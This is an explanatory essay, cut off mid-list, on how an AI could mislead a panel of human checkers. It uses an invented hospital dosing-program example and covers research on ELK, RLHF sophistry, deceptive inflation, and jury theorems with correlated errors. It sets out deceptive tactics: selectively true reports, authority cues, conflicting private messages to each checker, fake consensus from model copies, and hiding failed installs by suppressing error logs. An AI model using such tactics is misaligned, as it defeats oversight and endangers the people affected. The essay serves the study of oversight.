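# How a capable AI could mislead a group of human checkers, and what the evidence shows

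## Using a group of people to check an AI's claims

A verification group is a set of people who examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system's claims and combine their judgments into one verdict by voting, averaging or discussion. Each member, called a checker, judges whether a claim is true or a piece of work is sound. An organisation might use such a group to decide whether to act on an AI's advice, to train the AI, or to find out whether it is honest. One proposal goes further and defines an AI's claim as deceptive if the group would reject it after checking.

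Group checking is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at most of the skills a task requires. The field has made progress in limited settings. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no known literature on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

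### Why use several people

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) describe a dilemma for an overseer who cannot verify an AI's claim. The overseer can penalise the claim and lose the benefit of whatever the AI understands better than people do, or assume it is true and leave the AI free to lie. They conclude that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the system they evaluate. In 2021 they thought a group of human experts could still do this on almost all questions, but expected this to change. An AI agent may also act faster than a person can review its work, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

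In an invented example, a hospital uses a program that calculates drug doses for small children from their weight. An AI has rewritten part of the program and claims that the new version is safe to release. The hospital asks a programmer, a security engineer and a pharmacist to check the claim. It is false, because if two nurses update a child's record at the same moment, the program keeps the older weight and uses it to calculate the dose.

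None of the three could judge the whole claim alone. The programmer can read the code but doesn't know which dosing errors are dangerous, the pharmacist knows that but can't read the code, and the security engineer mostly knows how an outsider might break in. But each of them can rule things out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds a method on this kind of partial knowledge. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be sure that it is not a heart disease. Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's answer is right. When the specialist says no, the organiser checks whether the AI had chosen that answer. If q is the share of these questions on which the AI had not chosen the rejected answer,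 then (K − 1)q − (K − 2) is an unbiased estimate of the AI's accuracy. With four options, an AI that avoids the rejected answer 90% of the time is right about 70% of the time. Rejections carry less information than full answers, so at that accuracy the organiser needs nearly four times as many of them for an equally precise estimate.

The method grades an AI over many questions and assumes that a specialist's "no" is correct, but the hospital has only one decision to make. Its program is safe only if nothing is wrong anywhere. Three specialists who each find nothing wrong in their own field may still not have checked for faults that fall between the fields, such as the outdated weight.

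People also hope that several checkers will correct one another's mistakes. This works as long as the checkers tend to be wrong about different claims. When their mistakes tend to overlap, which researchers call correlated error, an extra checker corrects less, and we can calculate how much less using the arithmetic of voting.

A more basic worry about adding checkers is that they may all depend on what the AI shows them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People cannot follow its more complicated plans, so they judge each plan by what the vault's camera will show. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake looks as good on camera as a plan that protects it. Christiano and colleagues find more cameras and more attentive viewers sensible, but they don't rely on either, because a sophisticated enough AI might get past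 any number of sensors. The same objection applies to extra checkers if they all rely on one test report written by the AI.

### How the checking works

The procedure has four steps, and an organisation has choices to make at each.

1. The AI makes a claim and supports it. The hospital's AI submits "safe to release" with a summary of its changes, a set of test results and an offer to answer questions. Evans and colleagues think that an AI under evaluation should be able to present evidence for its statements, since evaluators get more answers right if they consider a wide range of arguments. The same permission gives a misleading AI its opening.
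2. The checkers examine the claim. They may read the code, run their own tests, question the AI or talk to each other, usually against a deadline. The organiser decides which of these they may do, and whether all of them see everything that the AI writes.
3. The organiser combines the verdicts. Suppose that only the pharmacist objects. Under majority rule the hospital releases the program. If every checker has a veto, it doesn't, but then one mistaken checker can also block sound software. Discussion gives the pharmacist a chance to win the others over, and gives them a chance to talk the pharmacist out of a correct objection.
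4. The organisation acts on the verdict. It may accept the claim and release the program, reward the AI for its work, or label the claim honest or deceptive. Evans and colleagues distinguish three similar uses: training a system, certifying it before deployment, and adjudicating complaints about it afterwards.

Judging whether the group was right requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the checkers' conclusions. For the dosing program, that might come from months of testing by a separate team. A false acceptance is the approval of a claim or piece of work that is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures false acceptances with the human false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people judge to be correct. If a group sees 20 unsafe programs and approves 5, its rate is 25%. The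 approval rate over all programs would be a poor substitute because it also rises when the AI's work gets better. A false rejection is the rejection of sound work or a true claim. If the verdict serves as a test of honesty, a false rejection labels a true claim as deceptive.

A false acceptance in a release decision results in one bad release at the hospital, but in training it probably does more lasting damage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method of training a language model on people's judgments. People rate a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the training process then adjusts the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and what rating the second model predicts. Training raises the predicted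 rating. If people tend to approve of confident wrong answers, the second model will tend to predict high ratings for them, and the first model can get more reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct.

Choosing raters carefully partly addresses this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes two problems as tractable, which are choosing good evaluators and evaluators seeing only part of the relevant information. It classes two others as fundamental, meaning that no improvement to RLHF could fully remove them. The first is that people cannot properly evaluate performance on very difficult tasks, and the second is that a model can mislead evaluators. A group brings more knowledge to the task, but a model can still mislead its members.

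### Four routes to a wrong verdict

The simplest way for the hospital's AI to get its faulty program approved is to make a persuasive case for it. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the claims are true or false. The AI's report might describe hundreds of real tests that the program passed, but none in which two nurses edit the same record at once. Every sentence in the report would be true, but the report would still be misleading because it tends to leave the reader with a false belief. Evans and colleagues noted that an AI held to strict standards of truthfulness could still cherry-pick its evidence, and suggested that users ask follow-up questions. That helps if the programmer thinks to ask about simultaneous edits.

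Authority cues are signs of expertise or certainty, such as a credential, a citation or a confident tone, that can raise belief without adding evidence. The report might cite a standard for medical software and put the AI's confidence at 99.9%. The citation is real evidence only if the standard covers simultaneous edits and the program meets it, which the pharmacist is badly placed to judge. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "bluffing" for exaggerated knowledge or confidence, and "obfuscation" for complex, authoritative-sounding text that conceals misinformation. A group with divided expertise may be more vulnerable to these cues than it appears, because most of its members are outside their own field on most parts of the claim.

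With several checkers, an AI can also tell each one something different. It can do this through private messages, which each reach only one checker, whereas a public message reaches all of them. Suppose the AI leads the programmer to think that the pharmacist is examining how weights reach the dose calculation, and leads the pharmacist to think that the programmer is. Both then skip it. If the messages had been public, either of them could have objected immediately. A private message may also be tailored to the recipient's traits, knowledge or concerns. Tailoring is not wrong in itself, and a rule against it would deprive checkers of useful explanations. A pharmacist, for example, needs an explanation about doses, not about code. Evans and colleagues were alarmed by tailoring combined with scale, where one system tells personalised lies to millions of people.

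Finally, the AI may create a false impression that others agree, called manufactured consensus. The report could arrive with approvals from five AI reviewers that are all copies of one model and so miss the same fault for the same reason. Or the AI could tell the security engineer in a summary that the other two are satisfied when neither has decided. The danger is that checkers will conform, moving towards the group's view. Conformity is informational when someone takes the others' agreement as a sign that they know something, and normative when someone goes along in order to fit in. Informational conformity is often reasonable, which makes it hard to train people out of it. When each person rationally follows the earlier verdicts and ignores their own evidence, they create an information cascade, in which many approvals can rest on one or two early judgments.

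A persuasive case or an authority cue can mislead a person working alone, so experiments on individuals can test for either. Whether it would mislead a group depends on whether the members fall for the same things and on what happens when they talk. Apparent agreement can also mislead one person at a time, which an experimenter can test by telling a participant what others supposedly think. Conflicting private messages require at least two recipients, and their effect depends heavily on whether the recipients tell each other what they were told.

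### Intent, habit and plain error

The hospital could receive the same misleading report from three very different models.

One model intends to mislead. It has information about the fault and omits it to win approval. The essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* uses "deception" for cases like this, where an AI knowingly gives people false or misleading information. It treats deceptive alignment as a much narrower case, where a model produces the outputs its trainers hope for to hide its own goal. Under the broader definition, a model that learns to trick strangers into sending it money is deceptive even if it doesn't know it is being trained.

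Another model has learned misleading habits without necessarily planning to mislead. Its reports leave out awkward cases because reports that did so earned better ratings during training. The essay concedes that sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, may be sincere in models such as GPT-4. Wen and colleagues use "unintended sophistry" for cases where ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right, and "intended sophistry" for cases where researchers deliberately induce misleading behaviour in order to study it. Both terms describe what the developers or researchers intended, and neither settles whether the model intends anything.

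The model may also have made a mistake that nothing in its processing detected, and its fluent prose makes the mistake look correct.

Chen and colleagues propose using behaviour alone to distinguish strategic falsehoods from errors. A false statement looks strategic if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the model, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what people believe and do. By that test, a trained habit can count as deception even without intent. An earlier survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2023), also treats deception as regular patterns of behaviour that create false beliefs while the system optimises for something other than truth. Other definitions compete with this broad one.

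The program goes out with its fault whether the model made a plain error, followed a bad habit or intended to mislead the three checkers, but the cause affects what would help. More thorough tests may be enough against plain error, while a bad habit calls for changing what training rewards. A model that intends to mislead could adapt to a new check once it has information about that check, so a safeguard that reliably catches mistakes may be much less effective against such a model.

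### What each kind of evidence can establish

Conceptual analysis can show that a definition has consequences its supporters would not want. For instance, if "deceptive" means "rejected by the group", a lie that fools every checker counts as honest. This kind of analysis doesn't show how often such lies would occur. With a formal model, researchers can prove that an arrangement fails or succeeds under stated assumptions, such as that checkers err independently of each other. Only observation can show whether real programmers and pharmacists fit those assumptions.

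Experiments on individuals can establish what causes people to accept false claims. If a researcher randomly assigns people to read a confident or a hesitant version of the same false claim, a difference in how often they accept it comes from the wording. But the researcher has to know which claims are false, which favours tasks with known answers, while the reason for using a group is to check claims whose answers nobody knows yet. When an issue has no established correct answer, studies of opinion change can measure persuasion but not whether people accepted something false. Experiments that instruct a model to deceive show what misleads people, but not whether a model would do the same without those instructions.

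Researchers who build lie detectors for AI face similar problems, and their research standards suit studies of human checkers just as well. About 25 of them voted on standards for their field at a workshop in February 2026. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) lists the ones they considered essential, which include establishing the ground truth, specifying exactly what phenomenon a method is meant to detect, and testing whether a result transfers to other settings.

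Experiments on social influence can show that people move towards what they believe others think, and experiments on real groups can show how discussion changes a verdict. But results from strangers who are shown invented majorities may not apply to specialists who have the code in front of them and their professional reputations at stake. Observation outside the laboratory is more realistic, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. It is a poor guide to how often it happens, though, because nobody would have reported an AI that misled its checkers completely.

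Trials that compare checkers who have a safeguard with checkers who don't come closest to showing whether the safeguard helps in practice. These trials need to count the true claims that checkers reject as well as the false ones they accept, because a group can avoid accepting any false claims by rejecting everything. A safeguard that works against today's model may also fail against one whose training rewarded getting past it. The workshop's participants thought this problem was so large that they treated it as a separate research question and didn't require every new method to solve it.

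## Defining deception by what people would conclude

Suppose the hospital takes the proposal literally. It counts a claim by its AI as deceptive if the programmer, the security engineer and the pharmacist would reject it after checking, and as honest if they would accept it. The AI claims that the new dosing program is safe and submits a supporting report. The report persuades all three, so the claim counts as honest even though the program gives some children the wrong dose.

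This is circular because the report helps to cause the verdict, and the verdict determines whether the report was honest. An AI can meet this standard by claiming only what is true or by changing what the group thinks, and the definition doesn't favour the first. The hospital also couldn't find out how often its group misses a deception. A deception that the group misses doesn't count as one, so the miss rate is zero however gullible the members are.

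The definition can also class true claims as deceptive. If the AI correctly reports a fault in a component that all three checkers trust, and they don't believe it, the report counts as deception. The AI would have scored better by repeating what they already thought. Under majority rule, replacing one checker can change a claim's classification from honest to deceptive, even though the program is the same.

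Whether something is deceptive depends on more than how people react, because deception involves a false belief. Whether two simultaneous edits produce a wrong dose, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Humor is different, since a joke that never makes anybody laugh is probably not funny. Researchers who define AI deception usually require something besides the audience's agreement, though they disagree about what.

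### One true sentence under four definitions

An AI might write in its report, "The new version passed all 400 tests." This is true, but none of the tests covers simultaneous edits, and the checkers conclude that the program is safe. If the group's own verdict determines what counts as honest, the sentence is honest.

The 2023 survey *AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One sentence can't establish a systematic pattern, so the hospital would have to read many of the AI's reports to see whether they regularly omit untested cases and whether winning approval explains the omissions. The survey's main example is CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend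 England against any invasion there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out a change of mind. The definition doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or goals in the literal sense, but applying it requires knowing that the audience's beliefs are false. The game record shows this in *Diplomacy*, but the hospital has no such record for its program.

A more traditional definition requires intention. Under this definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold to be true. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, attributes it to Ward and colleagues (2023). *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains the test for intention: an agent intended an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's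 example, a defender who is usually strong but occasionally weak faces an attacker who sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats. Because weakness is rare, the defender does best by always standing firm. A weak defender would retreat if the attacker were certain not to attack, so by this test it stands firm in order to prevent the attack.

Applying this criterion to the hospital example means supposing that the checkers would believe the program is safe whatever the report said. If the AI would then mention the missing test, it left the test out to create that belief. The sentence is then deceptive, unless the AI believes the program is safe. An AI that overlooked the fault has not deceived anyone. These formal definitions of belief and intention depend only on how an agent behaves, so researchers can apply them without deciding whether the agent has a mind. But they need to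 know how it would behave in situations that never arose.

Tarsney's own definition does not depend on the speaker's state of mind. He calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning after they have been given all the available relevant information and enough time to think about it. Suppose the pharmacist starts out thinking that the program is 50% likely to be safe, and would say 10% under semi-ideal conditions. A sentence that raises her estimate to 90% is deceptive. A sentence can also be deceptive if it moves her too far in the right direction. If she would say 70% under semi-ideal conditions, a sentence that raises her estimate from 50% to 95% leaves her 25 points away instead of 20.

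So the sentence about the 400 tests counts as deceptive whatever the AI intended, which seems right. But Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Even if we include the hospital's own files, that leaves out a fault that only the AI has detected. If the pharmacist would still trust the program after reading every file, the sentence has moved her towards the belief she would endorse, so under this definition the AI that kept quiet about the fault has not deceived her. That is a serious gap in a definition meant to cover AI systems with better information than ours.

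Evans and colleagues would have an evaluation body judge something narrower, "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI should have been able to recognise as such. The body can use everything known, including facts that emerged later, to decide whether a statement was false, but it judges negligence only by what the AI could have known, perhaps by comparing the statement with what other systems say in the same situation. A system's limited capability is no excuse, since a developer could otherwise deploy a weak system on purpose.

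The sentence about the tests is true, so it passes. Evans and colleagues accept this because tracing a statement's effects on people takes a lot of work and some victims never notice. They propose instead that an independent firm of auditors build up a public record of judging whether statements mislead. A user could then ask the AI whether those auditors would find its last answer misleading, and if they would, the AI would have to admit it or commit a negligent falsehood. Tarsney replies that people who receive advertising or political messages often can't ask anything, and that a capable AI might build enough unwarranted trust that nobody thinks to ask. The proposal also fails when a statement would fool the auditors themselves, because the question is about what they would conclude and the AI can truthfully answer no.

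### Whether motive can be left out

A common objection to defining deception by its effects is that every output misleads somebody about something. The test report, for example, may lead the security engineer to overestimate how many testers the hospital employs. If making someone's beliefs any less accurate counts as deception, all communication is deceptive and the label is useless. On this view, the definition must include motive, because only motive separates deception from the misunderstandings that any message produces.

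Tarsney's definition partly avoids this objection because it applies to one question at a time and to the effect a statement tends to have. A sentence can be deceptive about the program's safety without being deceptive about staffing, and the hospital can choose which questions it cares about. But a clumsy explanation that confuses most readers about safety still gets the same label as a calculated one. Tarsney accepts this, because a system that talks its operators into something harmful is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He allows that intent might matter for prediction, since a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances. The hospital can refuse the release without knowing the AI's motive, but it would want to know the motive before using the same AI again.

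Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" by a pattern of behavior instead of a motive. They consider what the AI would say in many slightly different situations, where the facts or its information had been different. A false statement is a lie if what the AI says across these situations closely follows what benefits it and hardly follows the facts. They wrote this definition for falsehoods, but it extends naturally to misleading truths. If the AI leaves the untested cases out of its report whether they are harmless or dangerous, and starts to mention them once approval no longer depends on the report, then approval explains the omission.

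The objection seems to show that a definition of deception must account for why the AI produced this output and not another. That account can describe what training and circumstances selected for, without mentioning a mind. But nobody can determine this from a single report, so three checkers looking at one claim might be able to tell that it is false but would struggle to tell whether it is deceptive.

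### An AI that answers as people would believe

An AI can also satisfy the group without trying to persuade it. Christiano and colleagues describe how this could happen in their story of the diamond in the vault. One model predicts the camera footage, which requires it to infer what will happen in the room. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the first model has inferred, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

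Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" converts the model's information about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever people can tell what happened. But if a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

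If we define deception by the group's verdict, the human simulator counts as perfectly honest, because it always gives the answer the group would reach, even when that answer is wrong.

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the story of the vault, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* sort most of the 197 entries into families and give a counterexample to each. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera, but a human simulator could earn that reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the footage. Others proposed penalising any reporter whose workings help to predict what people believe, but a simulator with scrambled workings would escape the penalty. These counterexamples are thought experiments, which show that a method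 isn't guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof that supports the same conclusion. It models a person who rates an AI's behaviour after seeing only part of it. The person forms a belief about what really happened and rates the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the person had seen everything, so it trains the AI towards whatever looks best.

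Call the true value of a course of events G, and the value that the person expects from what they saw G_obs. When G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the overestimation error. When it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything the AI does, this gives

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

When no behaviour both is best and looks best, the best-looking one has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the one that is really best. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the best-looking behaviour, and the right side must be too. This means the person overestimates more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates less, or both. Reducing underestimation is harmful here because the AI gives up true value to do it, which they call overjustification. They compare this to a doctoral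 student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, a person reading it can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide its failures. In another example, successful installations leave no trace in the log by default, and the person is too suspicious when a package isn't mentioned. Training then teaches the agent to fill the log with detail that the person would prefer not to read. Telling checkers to be more sceptical may therefore replace hidden failures with unwanted detail. Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations with an artificial evaluator, and the agent switched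 between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

The proof covers one evaluator with fixed preferences. It also assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not on anything the AI tells them. This rules out persuasion, but the AI's training still goes wrong. Three checkers who pooled all their observations and rated as one person would count as a single evaluator with a wider view, and the result would still hold unless the behavior that looked best to them was also the best. The proof does not cover a vote among checkers who see different things.

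### Ways out of the circle

The most direct repair is to ask people who have not heard the AI's case. The hospital could give a second group the claim and the code but not the AI's report, so that the report can't influence the verdict used to judge it. But the second group would then also miss anything true and useful in the report. If the people who read it accept the claim and the others reject it, the report may have misled its readers or taught them something, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Withholding the report also doesn't protect the other evidence. If the AI wrote the tests or controls the logs, the second group still sees what the AI has arranged for it to see. A human simulator could also pass this check, since it only needs to predict what the second group will conclude.

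Christiano and colleagues use a similar separation when they discuss how an AI might choose between possible futures. The people who judge a future should not be the people living in it, because otherwise the AI could score well by making the inhabitants easy to please. But the judges learn about that future from the AI's predictions, so the scheme works only if the AI already answers honestly.

A later group might do better, because in a year the hospital will have dosing records and perhaps an incident that exposed the fault. Evans and colleagues want evaluation bodies to mark many of their verdicts as provisional and keep reviewing them. But the children would receive their doses in the meantime. It's also unclear how long to wait, and the AI may have been influencing the later group all along. Christiano and colleagues imagine somebody who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by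 a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make more paperclips. Five years later, after much thought, this person has decided to devote their life to making paperclips and believes that everything went well.

As a defence, they suggest looking at all the versions of the person who might have seen some other advertisement that would have seemed just as good beforehand. Nearly all of those versions think the paperclips are a bad idea, so the one who disagrees is suspect. They call this their best guess and admit that making it precise would take much more work, including a way to ask an AI about things that never happened. Giving people more information may not remove the model's advantage either. Even with AI assistants to speed up research, people may need far more computation to understand something than a model needs to learn it.

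Idealised reflection replaces the actual group with an improved one. If its members knew everything and reasoned perfectly, they couldn't be wrong, and the circularity would disappear. But nobody can observe such people, and Tarsney fears that developers would fill in the answers from their own views about what is rational. He therefore settles for conditions that an experimenter could roughly create. He doesn't assume that people reason well under those conditions, so a whole group might reflect at length and still endorse a falsehood. Someone also has to decide whether the "relevant information" includes the AI's own arguments. If it does, the AI can influence the standard again, but leaving them out may withhold the best evidence.

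Applying this definition would also take a lot of work. To score one model, researchers would have to compare what many people believe about many questions before reading its output, after reading it, and after full reflection. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours per model, which he considers unrealistic at scale because developers can produce new variants so cheaply. He would train other AI systems to flag misleading statements and add context, but those systems would need checking too.

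Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed giving people an exam instead of asking them whether they agree. They listen to the AI and then answer randomly drawn questions with known answers. Their marks rise if the AI informs them and fall if it misleads them, however satisfied they feel. This avoids the circularity because the correct answers are set before the AI says anything, so persuasion cannot change them.

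The difficulty then lies in choosing the pool of questions. Suppose the hospital writes 1,000 questions about the dosing program, of which five concern simultaneous edits, and draws 20 for each exam. About 90% of exams will contain none of the five. Over many exams, the average mark is still a fair estimate of how people would do on the whole pool. But an explanation that corrects people on 100 minor points and misleads them on those five raises the average. If nobody at the hospital had thought of simultaneous edits, the pool would contain no questions about them. An exam can only cover what somebody already knows, and people need the AI's help most with everything else. An AI could in principle teach the examinable material faithfully and mislead people about the rest.

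### A verdict that makes something so, and a verdict that is evidence

A jury's verdict determines whether a defendant is legally convicted, but it is only fallible evidence of guilt, so a jury can convict an innocent person. The group's verdict on an AI's claim could likewise determine whether the claim is deceptive, or it could only be evidence of deception. Under the literal version of the proposal, the verdict settles the question, so an AI that persuades the group has made its claim honest. If the verdict is only evidence, the claim about the dosing program was false and the report was misleading from the start, even though three people failed to notice.

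Evans and colleagues clearly intend the evidential reading for their evaluation bodies, which they expect to make mistakes. They want evaluators to publish their reasoning in at least some cases, and they look for models in courts, Wikipedia and prediction markets. To save resources, exhaustive investigations would be rare, and automatic checks would predict what one would find. They worry most that a body might be captured, either because political interests take it over for propaganda or censorship, or because its idea of the truth becomes fixed by accident. Political interests that can choose the judges don't need to persuade them. If the verdict constituted honesty, whoever appointed the judges would decide what counted as honest. On the evidential reading, a captured body is merely wrong, and people with independent evidence can point that out. Evans and colleagues would therefore let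 an AI state almost any unorthodox view, even that the Earth is flat, if it admits that nearly everyone disagrees. They concede that such caveats may not protect some users against a highly skilled deceiver.

The evidential reading makes the definition non-circular, but a measurement problem remains. Suppose 30 of every 100 claims the hospital's AI makes are false, and the group accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. It accepts 63 true claims and 6 false ones, so an accepted claim has about a 9% chance of being false. Wen and colleagues found that training on people's approval can make an AI more persuasive. If the hospital's AI becomes so persuasive that the group also accepts 90% of false claims, the group accepts 63 true claims and 27 false ones. An accepted claim then has a 30% chance of being false, the same as before anyone checked, so the group's verdict is no longer evidence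 of whether a claim is true.

The hospital would notice this only if it measured the group's error rate again, with this AI and on claims whose truth it can establish some other way. It would then have to assume that the rate is the same for claims it can't establish, but those are the claims on which a human simulator would behave differently. Knowing the checkers' blind spots helps to some extent. Lang and colleagues gave the training process a correct model of what their artificial evaluator saw and believed, and in three of four test cases the agent then learned the best behaviour where standard training had failed. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and so the training process could not learn from any number of ratings whether the evaluator minded the suppression.

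## When many checkers are better than one: models of voting and herding

If the hospital treats its group's verdict as evidence, it needs to know how often the group is right and whether more checkers would help. The oldest answer is a theorem about majority votes that the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The encyclopedia article *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem and its successors apply only if one answer is correct regardless of how the group votes.

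### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", by majority vote. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. He also assumed independence, which means that learning whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, if groups have an odd number of members to avoid ties, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

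With three checkers who are each right 70% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For n checkers, the general formula adds up every way of getting a correct majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k checkers from n. For eleven checkers at 70%, the sum is about 92%.

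The theorem also works in reverse. If the AI makes a persuasive case for a false claim and each checker's accuracy falls to 40%, the majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time, less often than a single checker. To cause this, the AI needs to change only about three answers in ten.

| Number of checkers | Each right 70% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 70% of the time, but all wrong together on 15% of claims |
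|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 78% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 84% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 85% |

Adding checkers can also make a group less accurate if they are less able than the ones already there. If the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The hospital would do better to ask the pharmacist alone, but it would have to know that the pharmacist is the best checker. *Jury Theorems* warns that any sign of competence may be misleading.

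### When checkers make the same mistakes

A secret ballot stops checkers from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The hospital's three checkers have read the same report, may have learned the same methods and are working to the same deadline, so if the report misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others.

In the last column of the table, one kind of argument persuades every checker to give the wrong answer on 15% of claims. On the other 85% they err independently and are right about 82% of the time, so each checker's overall accuracy is still 70%. The group is wrong whenever the argument appears, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85%, however many checkers the hospital adds. Dietrich and List (2004) proved a general version of this result in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury grows, the probability that its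 majority is right approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. They also showed that even an unlimited number of jurors may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A hospital that wants to be 95% sure before a release may therefore need a new test, because having more people read the same report might never be enough.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that checkers' errors are independent and that each checker is more likely to be right than wrong. *Jury Theorems* describes a fundamental tension between these assumptions and considers them almost never justified together. If we apply the theorem to a single report, holding fixed everything the checkers share, including what the AI wrote, their remaining errors might well be independent. But if that report is misleading, each checker is more likely to be wrong than right, and the theorem predicts that a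 large group will almost certainly fail. If we instead average over good and bad reports, each checker's accuracy is above 50%, but their errors are correlated.

Researchers often summarise correlated error with an effective group size. If the errors of any two checkers have correlation r, then n checkers have an effective size of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlation r is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always errs together. With r = 0.3, eleven checkers have an effective size of 2.75, and adding more cannot raise it above 1/r, which is about 3.3.

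The formula describes how much the average of the checkers' judgments would vary by chance from claim to claim (its variance). Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance of a single judgment by n. Correlation between the judgments multiplies this result by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average varies as much as an average of fewer independent judgments would.

A group's effective size does not determine how often its majority is right. In the table's last column, the correlation is about 0.41, so the eleven checkers have an effective size of 2.1. Even three independent checkers would be right only 78% of the time, but this group is right 84% of the time because its shared errors are concentrated on a few claims. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models a shared influence, strong or weak, that pushes all the voters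 in the same direction on every claim. With the same 70% accuracy and the same correlation of 0.41, its formula gives a ceiling of about 75% instead of 85%. To predict its group's accuracy, the hospital would need to know which claims the errors fall on as well as how strongly they are correlated.

Measured correlations can be high, at least between AI systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives the panel an effective size of 2.2 independent judges. If judges with the same individual error rates had erred independently, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. The real panel reached 72%, about the same as its best member alone. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the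 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so an "error" in this experiment is a disagreement with most of the annotators. By the same measure, the annotators had an effective size of between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions. People's errors may therefore overlap less than language models' errors, but the comparison is rough because the annotators also supplied the answers that counted as correct.

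Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they asked one model the same question several times, its votes were almost identical, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. Approvals from five copies of one model should therefore count for little more than one approval. Different models also made many of the same errors. Neither experiment tested a group of human specialists with access to the code.

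### Checkers who vote in turn

Errors can also spread from one checker to the next. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another and see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Applied to checkers, the model starts with a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each checker has their own evidence, which points to the right answer with probability p. Everyone wants to be right, and anyone who finds the two answers equally likely flips a coin. With p = 70%, the votes develop as follows.

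1. The first checker has nothing else to go on and votes according to their own evidence. Everyone else can tell from the vote what that evidence was.
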